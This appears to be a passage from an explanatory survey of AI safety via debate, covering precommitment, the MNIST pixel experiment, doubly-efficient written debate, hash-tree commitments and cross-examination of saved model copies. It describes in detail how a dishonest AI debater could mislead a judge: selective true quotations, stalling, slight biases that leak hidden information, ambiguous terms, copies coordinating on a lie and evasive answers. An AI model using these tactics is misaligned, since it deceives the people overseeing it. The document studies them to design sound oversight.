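The check catches false statements, but a debater may be able to mislead the judge without making any. In the debate about Perat and Evelyn, the debater with the wrong answer opened with a genuine quotation, in which Evelyn danced for Perat every night and he never took his probe from her mind. The debater left out the detail, a few words later in the story, that she could elude the probe without much difficulty. The quotation passed the software's check but gave the wrong impression. Because the debater used part of the real story, it didn't have to invent a false world or keep one consistent.

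The natural remedy is for the opponent to supply the missing words, as happened here. Irving and colleagues would go further and have the judge punish a debater whom the other side has shown to be misleading, even if that leaves the original question unanswered. Both remedies take time in the debate, and in Kovařík and Carey's model, a debater can exploit this.

In the model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, then truthfully reveals one feature per turn for N turns. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them perfectly on each revealed feature. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

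Kovařík and Carey prove that if the answer depends on no more than N features, both debaters do best by giving the true answer, since either could reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on even one more, this guarantee no longer holds, and for some questions the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose a ship is seaworthy only if all twenty of its compartments are watertight. All twenty are, but the judge gives each a 50% chance of leaking. Each debater has ten turns. The honest debater uses them to show that ten compartments are watertight, while the other makes true statements about the paintwork. The judge then puts the chance that the remaining ten are watertight at 1 in 1,024, and so decides that the ship isn't seaworthy.

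A judge who reasoned as in the pixel game would ask why the second debater, with ten chances, never showed a leak. The judge in this model can't ask that, because it treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. The debaters also can't make the general claim that all twenty compartments are watertight, which one leak would refute. Kovařík and Carey say that general claims, and holding debaters to them, seem critical to the success of debate. The ship example is therefore a warning about debates that consist only of evidence, and applies less to debates in which debaters make claims and are held to them.

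Stalling is harder to deal with. Suppose the second debater truthfully says that the ship failed an inspection in March. The ship was repaired and passed in April, but the judge thinks it is unsafe until the honest debater mentions this. If the correction takes five facts, one misleading statement uses up five of the honest debater's turns. A judge who treats silence as an admission makes this worse, because an honest debater who has run out of turns will seem to have conceded.

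In some debates in the model, each new fact swings the judge's opinion and whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order of speakers greatly changes the outcome, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

A debater can also get the right verdict while influencing what else the judge learns. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater correctly proves that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody argues against that suggestion because the debate isn't about the cause.

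They analyse this in a debate about a long calculation that involves chance. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit will be a 1. The opponent makes an independent estimate and can call in the judge if the two probabilities differ too much. The first debater also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact, and shifts every report slightly up if the fact is true and slightly down if it is false.

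Holland and colleagues prove that if the shifts are small enough, the debater's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within 1.5 percentage points of the chance that the calculation comes out in the debater's favour. The judge's view of the debate still carries more information about the hidden fact as the number of steps grows. The proof assumes that no step's outcome is nearly certain and that the judge doesn't already more or less know the hidden fact.

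Under the theorem, the largest safe shift is about 1 part in 2,400, and at that size the guaranteed leak takes nearly six million steps to reach its maximum. The theorem proves that a debater has some room to pursue another aim even when the reports are accurate and the verdict is correct. But it measures only how much information the debate gives away, so it doesn't prove that the judge comes to believe anything false.

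Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent steps as well as the error in a single step. Averaging helps because shifts in the same direction add up, while random errors tend to cancel out. A debater whose shifts are large enough for this test to catch wins at most one time in 150, while one who reports without bias still wins at least three times in five when the claim is true. The judge has to check more, because by their formula the run must be longer than 256 steps before the test is sure to catch any of the shifts that were previously safe.

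## Committing to an answer before the debate

A judge can check only what a debater has already said, so an adaptive liar gains by leaving things unsaid for as long as possible. Precommitment limits this by making the debater state an answer, or a whole argument, before the debate begins, in a form that nobody can change later. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of committing to an answer in the handwritten-digit experiment that accompanied their 2018 proposal.

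### A liar who doesn't have to name a digit

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image and take turns revealing one pixel each to a judge, who sees only four or six pixels in total. Every revealed pixel must be part of the digit. The honest player wants the judge to recognise the digit, and the liar wants the judge to get it wrong.

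The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had already trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen stroke pixels. It is right 48.2% of the time when given four random pixels and 59.4% when given six. The players are untrained search programs. Before each move, a player tries out 10,000 continuations of the game (rollouts) and uses the judge to score how each one ends. Both players therefore come close to the best possible play against this judge.

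Irving and colleagues ran the game under two rules. With precommitment, the liar names a wrong digit before the first move, and the judge only decides whether that digit or the true one fits the pixels better. Without precommitment, the judge chooses among all ten digits, and the liar wins if it picks any of the nine wrong ones.

| Pixels shown | Who moves first | Honest player wins without precommitment | Honest player wins with precommitment |
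|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment cut the liar's share of wins from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six.

Suppose the digit is a 3 and the honest player has one pixel left to reveal. A pixel from the upper right-hand curve would rule out a 5 but not a 2, and a pixel from the lower right-hand curve would rule out a 2 but not a 5. If the liar has committed to one of these answers, the honest player reveals the pixel that rules it out. If the liar hasn't committed, the honest player can rule out only one of the two, and the liar then steers the judge towards the other.

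The two rules differ in the order of "some" and "every":

- With precommitment, the liar needs *some* wrong digit that works against *every* way the honest player might play.
- Without it, the liar needs, for *every* way the honest player might play, *some* wrong digit that works.

A liar who can meet the stricter requirement can always meet the looser one, but the reverse isn't always true. Irving and colleagues make the same point about the honest player, who has fewer arguments to cover when the liar declares its argument in advance.

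The order of play also matters much less once the liar has committed. Moving second is an advantage because it lets a player react. With four pixels, moving second raised the honest player's win rate by 17 points without precommitment and by 3 points with it. Kovařík and Carey treat a large effect of speaking order as a sign that a debate isn't tracking the truth. By that test, precommitment removes most of the problem here.

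### How far the digit experiment goes

Irving and colleagues report that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. Part of that gain comes from an easier task, because the judge chooses between two digits when the debaters commit to their answers first, instead of among all ten when shown random pixels. Debate without precommitment keeps all ten options, so its 74.4% accuracy is the fairer comparison with 59.4%.

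The uncommitted liar is also freer than any liar in an ordinary debate, because it never has to claim anything and any wrong guess by the judge counts as a successful lie. In a debate in words, both sides state their answers at the start, so the experiment supports a rule that debate already had. Irving and colleagues say that the committed game is closer to what they mean by debate and that they included the uncommitted one for illustration.

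On the other hand, the researchers' setup favored the committed liar. For each image, they played separate games for all nine wrong digits and gave the liar the win if any of the nine succeeded. They averaged three games for each lie so that the liar wouldn't benefit from a lucky run of the search. A liar who had to choose one digit without trying the others would presumably have done worse.

Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players reveal only stroke pixels. The honest player could prove that a digit wasn't an 8 only by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, which the rule didn't allow, and holding a liar to one answer doesn't help if the honest side can't show the evidence against it.

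The liar also couldn't fake a pixel, so all the evidence in the game was genuine, and nobody had to invent supporting claims or defend them under questioning. The experiment shows that it matters whether a liar can switch between final answers, but it doesn't test a liar who keeps the final answer and improvises the reasons for it, as Alice did with her seven primes.

### Answer, argument and meaning

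Alice committed to "seven" at the start, but she could still decide where to put her extra prime after hearing what Bob asked.

She would have much less room to adjust her lie if she had to write down all 31 counts before Bob said anything. Her answers would be fixed, so even if Bob could ask about one number before the halving started, she couldn't move her extra prime to avoid his question. The answers still wouldn't be globally coherent, but Bob could read them all and look for a false count before deciding where to attack.

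An author can write down an argument without committing to what its words mean. Alice could put all 31 counts on paper and still wait to say whether she was counting 1 as a prime. A list of definitions helps only with the words she and Bob thought to define.

### One side writes and the other points

In *AI safety via debate*, only the opening answer is fixed in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, study a debate in which one side writes out its entire case. It has three steps:

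1. Alice writes out every step of a computation that, according to her, gives the answer "yes".
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads that step and those entries, and checks whether the step follows. If it does, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

"Computation" here includes instructions in ordinary language that call for human judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Deciding whether a study is clearly flawed takes human judgement. Alice carries out the plan and records each decision with the text that supports it. If she has thrown out a sound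 study, Bob points to that decision, and the judge only has to look at that study instead of the whole literature.

If Alice is right, she writes the true record, and every step Bob might point to will pass. If she is wrong, Bob can find a bad step by running the same computation himself. Their records start from the same question and end in different answers, so there is a first entry where they differ. That entry depends only on what comes before it, which is the same in both records, so Alice's version is wrong even if the judge accepts all her earlier entries.

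The theorem for this protocol gives three resource requirements. T is the number of steps in the computation, and l is the length of each question that the computation puts to human judgement. O(…) means "at most some constant multiple of", where the constant doesn't depend on T or l.

| What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing time of the honest debater | O(T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(l log T) |
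| Questions to human judgement | O(1) |

The logarithm again comes from the bits needed to say which step is in dispute. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the debate doubly efficient. The number of questions to people stays the same no matter how long the computation is. The debaters also need human judgements, but they predict them from what they have learned, and only the judge's question goes to a real person. The result holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing time.

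Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as a theorem about debate with cross-examination, which they define as letting the participants question separate copies of the debaters and letting the judge read selected parts of the record instead of all of it. This protocol uses only the selective reading. Alice can't adapt to what Bob points at because she has already finished writing.

The same paper has a protocol without cross-examination that resembles the prime debate. Alice states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through the computation, Bob chooses the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step is left. Alice never states most of the steps and can invent the ones she does state as she goes, yet Bob still wins every time she is wrong. As long as he can run the computation himself, he doesn't need her to commit to a full record, but a full record reduces the judge's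 work. In the halving protocol, the judge's time is O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory the computation uses, which may be far larger than l.

People don't always judge the same case in the same way, so the paper also has a protocol in which Alice states a probability at each step. Holland and colleagues later used this protocol to study leaks of hidden information. Alice can't write the whole record in advance, because chance decides how it continues. The two sides jointly produce the random number that decides each outcome only after she has stated her probability. If she saw the number first, she could set her probability just above or below it to get the outcome she wanted. In the caffeine example, she might say that a person would call a certain study flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of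 them call the study flawed.

In this version, the number of questions people must answer rises to O(K²), where K measures how strongly small changes in individual judgements can change the final answer. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and in the worst case K is as large as T. The honest side's guaranteed chance of winning also falls from certainty to three in five, although repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises it again.

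All these results assume that the honest debater can predict human judgements very accurately. The protocol relies on this assumption to meet the condition that the opponent can tell which part is false.

### Binding someone to a text through a short string

The judge in the written debate has to be sure that Alice wrote the entry before Bob pointed to it. When developers train debaters on their own computers, they can save the text. Cryptographers have a method for cases where the text is too long to send or nobody trusts the computer that stores it. People who pay others to run large computations already use this method to settle disputes.

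The method relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Changing the text changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to commit to the full record of a computation. The bottom row contains the hashes of the record's entries. Each hash above that row is the hash of the two below it joined together, and the single hash at the top is the root. Alice hands over the root before the debate and keeps the text.

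Suppose Alice has committed to eight entries and the judge wants to see the third. She sends entry 3 and three strings: the hash of entry 4, the string covering entries 1 and 2, and the string covering entries 5 to 8. The judge hashes entry 3, joins the result with the hash of entry 4 and hashes again, then does the same with each of the other two strings in turn. If the final result matches the root, entry 3 is the one she committed to. The judge needs to know only the root beforehand, as *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) explains.

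Each time the number of entries doubles, opening one takes one more hash. Opening one of a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, according to Quipu-Log, the manual of a record-keeping program. Opening one of the 2,097,151 counts in the larger prime game would take 21.

Alice can't open the third entry in two different ways. If two different entries led to the same root, two different inputs in the tree would have the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) states this property, called binding, for liars with realistic computing power, who have only a negligible chance of breaking it. A liar with unlimited power could search until it found two texts with the same hash, so a hash tree doesn't hold against such a liar, although the theorem about written debates does.

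Alice can commit to false entries as easily as to true ones, and Bob can't find an error by looking at a root. He needs the full text or a record of his own to compare with hers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) compares two records to check the training of AI models. A client pays two companies to do the same training run, and they return different models. Both have saved and hashed the state of the model at intervals. A referee finds the first interval in which their hashes differ, and the companies rerun only that stretch with more frequent hashes. They repeat this until the referee has narrowed the disagreement to a single training step, and then to a single mathematical operation, which the referee recomputes. With 20 saved states at each level, the companies rerun less than 6% of the training. If at least one company is honest, the referee accepts its result.

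The hashes for the operations inside the disputed step must combine into the hash the company gave earlier for the whole step, so the company can't change its account partway through the search. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) shows why this matters when many parties can join a dispute. An earlier design let parties lie during the search, and it failed because a saboteur could give the right final answer and then make it lose by defending it with false steps. To prevent this, each party must commit at the start to a hash tree covering every step.

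These methods work only if honest parties get identical results. Arun and colleagues had to write special software because different chips add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. Two honest debaters who predict human judgements will differ far more often than two chips, so a difference between their records wouldn't prove that either had lied.

Chen and colleagues use a commitment so that no opponent is needed. A single AI system commits to every question it would ask people, along with the answers. It then proves cryptographically that those answers lead to its conclusion, and reveals a few question-answer pairs at random for people to check. This works if a small share of wrong answers wouldn't change the conclusion. If one wrong answer can reverse it, a liar still can't change its false answer after committing, but the random checks will probably miss it.

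### Arguments too long to write

In a comment reproduced in *All of John Schulman's Comments + Replies*, Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested a simple rule for debates in words. Before the debate, each debater writes a detailed argument in language the judge can follow and reads the opponent's. During the debate, each may quote short passages from the opponent's text. The honest debater should be able to find a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If the honest debater says a passage has no support, the opponent must point to the sentences that support it.

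Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But it takes time proportional to the length of the argument, so it works only for questions where the debaters can write down the whole argument. She said that, in complexity-theory terms, it "gives us MA, not PSPACE as originally hoped".

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a wizard with unlimited computing power who may lie. He gives Arthur a written proof that the answer to a question is yes. Arthur is an ordinary computer that can toss coins, and he reads the proof and accepts or rejects it. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a way of checking such that:

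- when the answer is yes, there is a proof that he accepts with probability above 2/3;
- when the answer is no, he accepts every possible proof with probability below 1/3.

The proof's length and Arthur's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Arthur can make his chance of error as small as he likes by repeating the check. Merlin has to write the proof before Arthur tosses his coins, so he can't adapt it to what Arthur examines.

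PSPACE contains every problem in MA, and complexity theorists generally believe that it contains many others. A halving debate over the number of primes up to 2^100 takes 100 splits, and Alice states 201 counts. If she had to write out the whole tree before the debate, she would need about 2.5 × 10^30 counts.

The halving debate works at that scale only if Bob can tell which count is false. In their update, Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have realistic computing power, judges can trust only conclusions in MA anyway, because a long argument may contain an error that neither debater can find. Requiring written arguments therefore loses less than the comparison with PSPACE suggests.

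They also question whether a debate is necessary when the arguments are short enough to write out. Both sides could write their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. The advantage of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' written debate is that the opponent leads a real person to one disputed step, so nobody has to trust the model to judge every step as a person would.

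The limit still excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. AI systems may have the same difficulty. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open how to handle computations that have no written record of manageable length, and a 2024 follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, addresses this question. A model may have learned shortcuts that give it an answer quickly, while a version that people could check might be as long as the model's training data.

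The post discusses expanding the argument only where someone disputes it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and each of them breaks down into 1,000 steps that a person can check. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Alice writes the first 1,000, Bob picks one, and she expands only that one, she writes 2,000. But she writes the second 1,000 after Bob has chosen, and she never has to work out how she would have expanded the other 999.

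## Questioning copies that do not know how the debate went

When an argument is too long to write down, Alice can improvise most of it. Bob would like to know what she would have said if the debate had gone another way, but the Alice he is arguing with knows how it went. If Alice is an AI, developers can save a copy of her at any point and question it later, and the copy won't know what happened after it was saved. Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination. They added it to their 2019 physics debates after finding that a liar could still change what a claim meant, even under rules strict enough to hold a debater to one claim.

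### The iceberg's displacement

One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms and the tub is full to the brim. To float, the iceberg has to push aside 90 litres of water. At first, the submerged ice pushes aside 70 litres and the bubble the other 20. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until the ice alone pushes aside 90 litres. The total hasn't changed, so nothing spills.

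| What "the iceberg" means | Displacement before | Displacement after | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and air | 90 litres | 90 litres | False | Would follow |
| Ice only | 70 litres | 90 litres | True | Doesn't follow |

If the opponent denied that the displacement had increased, the dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If the opponent denied that the water would spill, the debater could say that it meant the ice and the air together. Each meaning supports only half of the argument.

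Barnes and colleagues list several more ways to read the phrase. "Displacement" could refer to the volume under the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and it might include displaced air. Debaters had 250 characters per argument, which was too few to rule out every unwanted reading. The judge couldn't just rule against ambiguous debaters, because honest ones will also be ambiguous at times.

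The honest debater could point out that the opponent had used the phrase one way early in the argument and another way later. This worked only some of the time, because the judge had to compare two rounds of a debate about unfamiliar physics. The honest debater could also ask for a definition before choosing what to attack. That is enough when a phrase has two meanings, but if defining a concept precisely takes more text than the judge can read, the liar will always have at least two meanings left to choose from.

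### How cross-examination works

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote, cross-examination has four steps:

1. A debater makes a claim, raises an objection or answers a question. The system saves a copy of the debater as it was immediately afterwards.
2. At any later point, the opponent can pick out that piece of text and write a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
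4. The opponent can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose one answer to quote to the judge in place of an argument.

The copy has seen the debate only up to its own statement, so, as Barnes and Christiano put it in their update, it doesn't know which branch the debaters went on to discuss. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the parts of it that the opponent quotes.

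In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater quotes that answer and argues that the water needn't spill, because the total displacement may not have changed. If they usually answer "both", the honest debater attacks the premise, because the air escapes from the water rather than sinking lower in it.

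The prime debate shows the same choice. Alice says there are five primes up to 10, of which two are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but her total counts 5 twice. If the range starts above 5, no prime is counted twice, but the range contains only 7. In the example by Barnes and colleagues, the copy answers that the range starts above 5, so the honest debater challenges the count of two.

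Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that language models are easy to copy. Developers can run several copies, or delete the later messages from the text that one model receives. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses "cross-examination" to mean the written debate described in the previous section, in which nobody questions a copy.

Separated copies can also produce a random number that neither side controls. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for uncertain human judgements, a copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either debater chose at random, the result is random whatever the other chose.

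### Why inconsistent answers don't help

If a liar under cross-examination always gives the same answer, the opponent knows what the claim means and can attack the part of the argument that this meaning makes false. If the answers differ, the opponent can show two of them to the judge. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that they did either.

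How likely is the opponent to find two different answers? Suppose that each copy says "only the ice" with probability q and "both" otherwise, independently of the other copies. The probability that m copies all agree is

q^m + (1 − q)^m.

| Probability of the more common answer | Chance that ten copies all agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A liar that chooses its answers at random will almost certainly contradict itself. One that gives the same answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting through ten questions without a contradiction, but the opponent can then treat that common answer as the liar's real position. If the liar says something else later in the debate, the opponent needs only one copy to give the common answer. The chance that none of ten copies does is one in ten billion if each gives it 90% of the time, and about one in a thousand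 if each gives it only slightly more than half the time.

The same arithmetic works against honest debaters who make mistakes. If an honest debater misreads a question one time in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies will give a wrong answer, and the opponent can quote that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would help the judge tell an occasional mistake from a frequent one, but it would also give the judge more to read.

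Cross-examination also helps when neither debater has been ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues note that debaters can use it to settle in advance which claims they both accept, and to make an opponent take a position on a question it might otherwise avoid.

### A computation too large to describe

A single question can settle what an iceberg is, but some claims have far too many details to ask about. To show that the method might also work for these claims, Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2^n steps on a computer whose memory holds more than the judge can read in the whole debate.

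Alice falsely claims that the computation ends in a certain state. As in the halving protocol, she describes the state of the memory halfway through, and Bob disputes one half. But her description can be vague enough to fit an enormous number of exact states. Only one midpoint follows from the true starting state, and only one leads to the end state she claimed. These two midpoints differ in at least one bit, so at the first split Bob can ask her for that bit and dispute whichever half her answer makes false.

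After two splits, Bob may have only vague descriptions of the start, middle and end of a stretch of the computation. Many exact middle states fit some version of the start, and many others fit some version of the end. None fits both, but Bob would need exponentially many questions to find out which half is wrong.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice saved at the start of the debate for any bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which stretch of the computation is in dispute, so it can't choose its answer to suit that stretch. If copies give one answer more than half the time for every bit at every step, those majority answers form a complete record of the computation, even though Alice hasn't written any of it down. Bob can therefore follow a false half at each split until only one step remains, as he would if she had written out the record.

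A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read them. If Alice gives the same bits as her copies usually do, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes a bit, Bob asks copies of her from the start of the debate for that bit until one contradicts her. If the copies are evenly split on a bit, he can quote two that disagree.

Bob needs to know how the copies would answer about far more bits than he could ask about. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does, because both debaters are copies of the same model. A commenter on their write-up objected that two copies with separate puzzles would each work on their own and know little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their training, for example if both were one network that the developers run once for each side. Sharing computations would let Bob know what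 Alice is thinking, but it wouldn't help if neither of them can find the error.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

Ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who would win with perfect play by trying every sequence of moves. It needs only enough memory for one transcript, since it can erase each sequence before it tries the next. With cross-examination, the computer can't check each sequence separately and then erase it, because Alice's answers in one have to match her answers in all the others.

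The idea of separating people to check a story is much older than AI debate. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) brought it into computer science with two provers who try to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The paper compares the provers to suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi. An interrogator then keeps them in separate rooms and asks random questions. Ben-Or and colleagues were mainly interested in cryptography, and left open whether two provers could prove more than one prover could.

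Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that separated provers are equivalent to a single prover who must fix every possible answer before the questioning starts. In one of their tests, which closely resembles asking ten copies, the verifier puts each question to a fresh, randomly chosen group of provers and rejects the proof unless the whole group agrees. They also proved that no system of this kind can verify problems outside NEXP.

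In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that interactive proofs with two provers can handle every problem in NEXP. With one prover, whose answers can depend on earlier questions, they can handle only those in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund attribute the whole increase to this "seemingly slight difference" between adaptive and fixed answers.

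Their paper also gives a simple way to enforce fixed answers with two provers. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the other. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier has asked, so its answer can depend only on that question. If the first prover adapts even one of 100 answers so that it differs from the second prover's, the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of noticing. Over 1,000 such rounds, the chance that the verifier never notices is at most about 1 in 23,000.

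Babai and colleagues mention an earlier result that is even closer to debate. Peterson and Reif had described NEXP using a game in which two teammates can't communicate with each other, but their opponent talks to both. In a debate with cross-examination, Alice and her saved copy are the teammates, and Bob is the opponent.

The proofs about separated provers don't carry over directly to questions that depend on human judgement. Babai and colleagues turn the statement being proved into a polynomial, which requires an exact formula, and nobody has a formula for what a person would decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about such proofs are false when a computation can consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box. Fortnow and colleagues had already constructed a black box for which some problems much simpler than the hardest in NEXP have no proof by separated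 provers. Debate can still check computations efficiently in this setting because it has an opponent who looks for the error.

The NEXP result also requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Debates between realistic debaters are still limited to problems in MA, even with cross-examination, but using copies to stop a liar from adapting does carry over to real systems.

### Copies can agree on a lie

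Cross-examination forces a debater to give the same answer each time a question is asked, but it doesn't force all her answers to be consistent with each other. Suppose Alice adds one to her count of primes for every range that contains 15. Her copies follow the same rule, so Bob gets the same answer however often he asks. To expose her, he still has to know that 15 isn't prime, and the judge has to be able to check it.

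The copies can agree on this lie without communicating. They are the same model with the same information, and if they all conclude that 15 is prime, they will all say so. The theory allows this, because Ben-Or and colleagues let the provers plan together as much as they like. Separation is only supposed to stop a liar from changing the lie in response to something the copy doesn't know.

This method fails if the copy can guess how the debate went. Suppose Bob asks what "the iceberg" means only when he is attacking the claim about the spill. A copy that has learned this habit can tell from the question that he is attacking that claim, and will choose the same convenient meaning as the live debater. Asking ten copies doesn't help, since they will all make the same guess. Bob can prevent this by asking before he has decided what to attack, or by always asking the question in the same words,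 whichever claim he attacks.

A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues raised a version of this problem and suggested questioning the live debater as soon as an ambiguity appears, without going back to an earlier point. The questioner might then have to drop one line of questioning and start another, which would take longer, but it would no longer matter whether a copy could predict the debate.

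### Staying unpredictable

A lying debater is better off if its opponent does not know which false story it will tell, but its own copies must know the story or they will contradict one another. The opponent is another copy of the same model, so any reasoning that helps the liar's copies agree on a story may also help the opponent predict it.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and they have no way to agree on one in secret. If both members of a team always play rock, the other team will learn to play paper. If they each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Whatever one team does, the other can adjust, which gives the first team a reason to change. Barnes and colleagues suspect that debate with cross-examination has no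 equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to change), and that training might therefore be unstable.

An honest debater describing the facts doesn't need to be unpredictable. But an opponent's best attack on a liar depends on which lie the liar's copies would tell, and the liar's best lie depends on where the opponent is likely to attack. Training could therefore cycle, with each side adjusting to the other's latest strategy.

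Ordinary debate is a two-player zero-sum game, and the minimax theorem makes the equilibria of such games relatively easy to describe and compute. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) studies the more general case where each side is a team whose members share a goal but can't fully coordinate. A debater and its saved copies are such a team, so the guarantees for two players don't automatically apply to them.

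Copies that secretly share random numbers could coordinate their lies. The provers in Ben-Or and colleagues' paper share a list of random numbers, which they could use to choose the same lie without the verifier being able to predict it. The copies' answers would still be fixed within one debate, but Bob would have to discover them by asking, and he could not ask for them all if there were exponentially many. Developers can prevent this coordination by giving each copy its own random numbers.

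### Evasive and obscure answers

A liar may try not to answer if both a fixed answer and a varying one would hurt its case. A copy asked whether a claim is true might reply that the question is badly framed and that the claim is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question to deal with the complaint and, if the copy still won't answer, quoting the refusal to the judge.

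Their main reply is that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the earlier answer. A liar has to commit to something specific to build an argument. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method, and that cross-examination might give a losing debater new ways to cause confusion and force a draw.

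Honest debaters can also be inconsistent when a question has no clear answer. A commenter suggested more sophisticated versions of the question of whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. If an honest model answered "yes" to such a question half the time, ten copies would almost certainly disagree. A dishonest opponent could search for questions like this and present the disagreement as evidence of lying.

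The judge has to consider whether a disagreement affects the argument. Whether "the iceberg" includes air changes the argument about the spill, but whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound doesn't matter to a physics debate. The judge also has to recognise when different words mean the same thing, as when one copy says "dog" and another might say "canine". Cross-examination reduces how much the judge has to read, but deciding whether two answers really conflict can still take judgement.

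### Versions for human debaters

Barnes and colleagues were experimenting with people, whom they couldn't copy, so they designed two substitutes.

The simpler one uses backtracking. If a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the questioner can return the debate to the round where that statement appeared. The other debater confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. Suppose the questioner expected "the iceberg" to include the air and attacked the claim that displacement increases, but then learns that the term means only the ice. The questioner can go back and attack the claim about the spill instead.

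If a debate reaches the end without backtracking, both debaters were able to predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as having those answers in writing. But a debate could in principle take exponentially long, and a debater about to lose could keep backtracking to avoid losing. The method therefore depends on the debaters' good faith. To minimize backtracking, Barnes and Christiano have the debaters tell each other as much as possible in advance about how they intend to answer.

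The other substitute uses teams of two and relies less on good faith. Alice and Bob each have a partner, and both partners leave the room before the debate. Alice and Bob can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Bob suspects that Alice has tailored an answer to the way the debate went, he can challenge it:

1. Alice's partner reads the debate and notes only up to the statement in question, then answers the same question.
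2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and sees both answers, without being told who gave which.
3. Bob's partner guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

If Alice has changed her meaning to suit the debate, her answer should differ from her partner's in a predictable way. To protect herself, she has to write notes clear enough for her partner to give the same answer, so she must decide early what she means.

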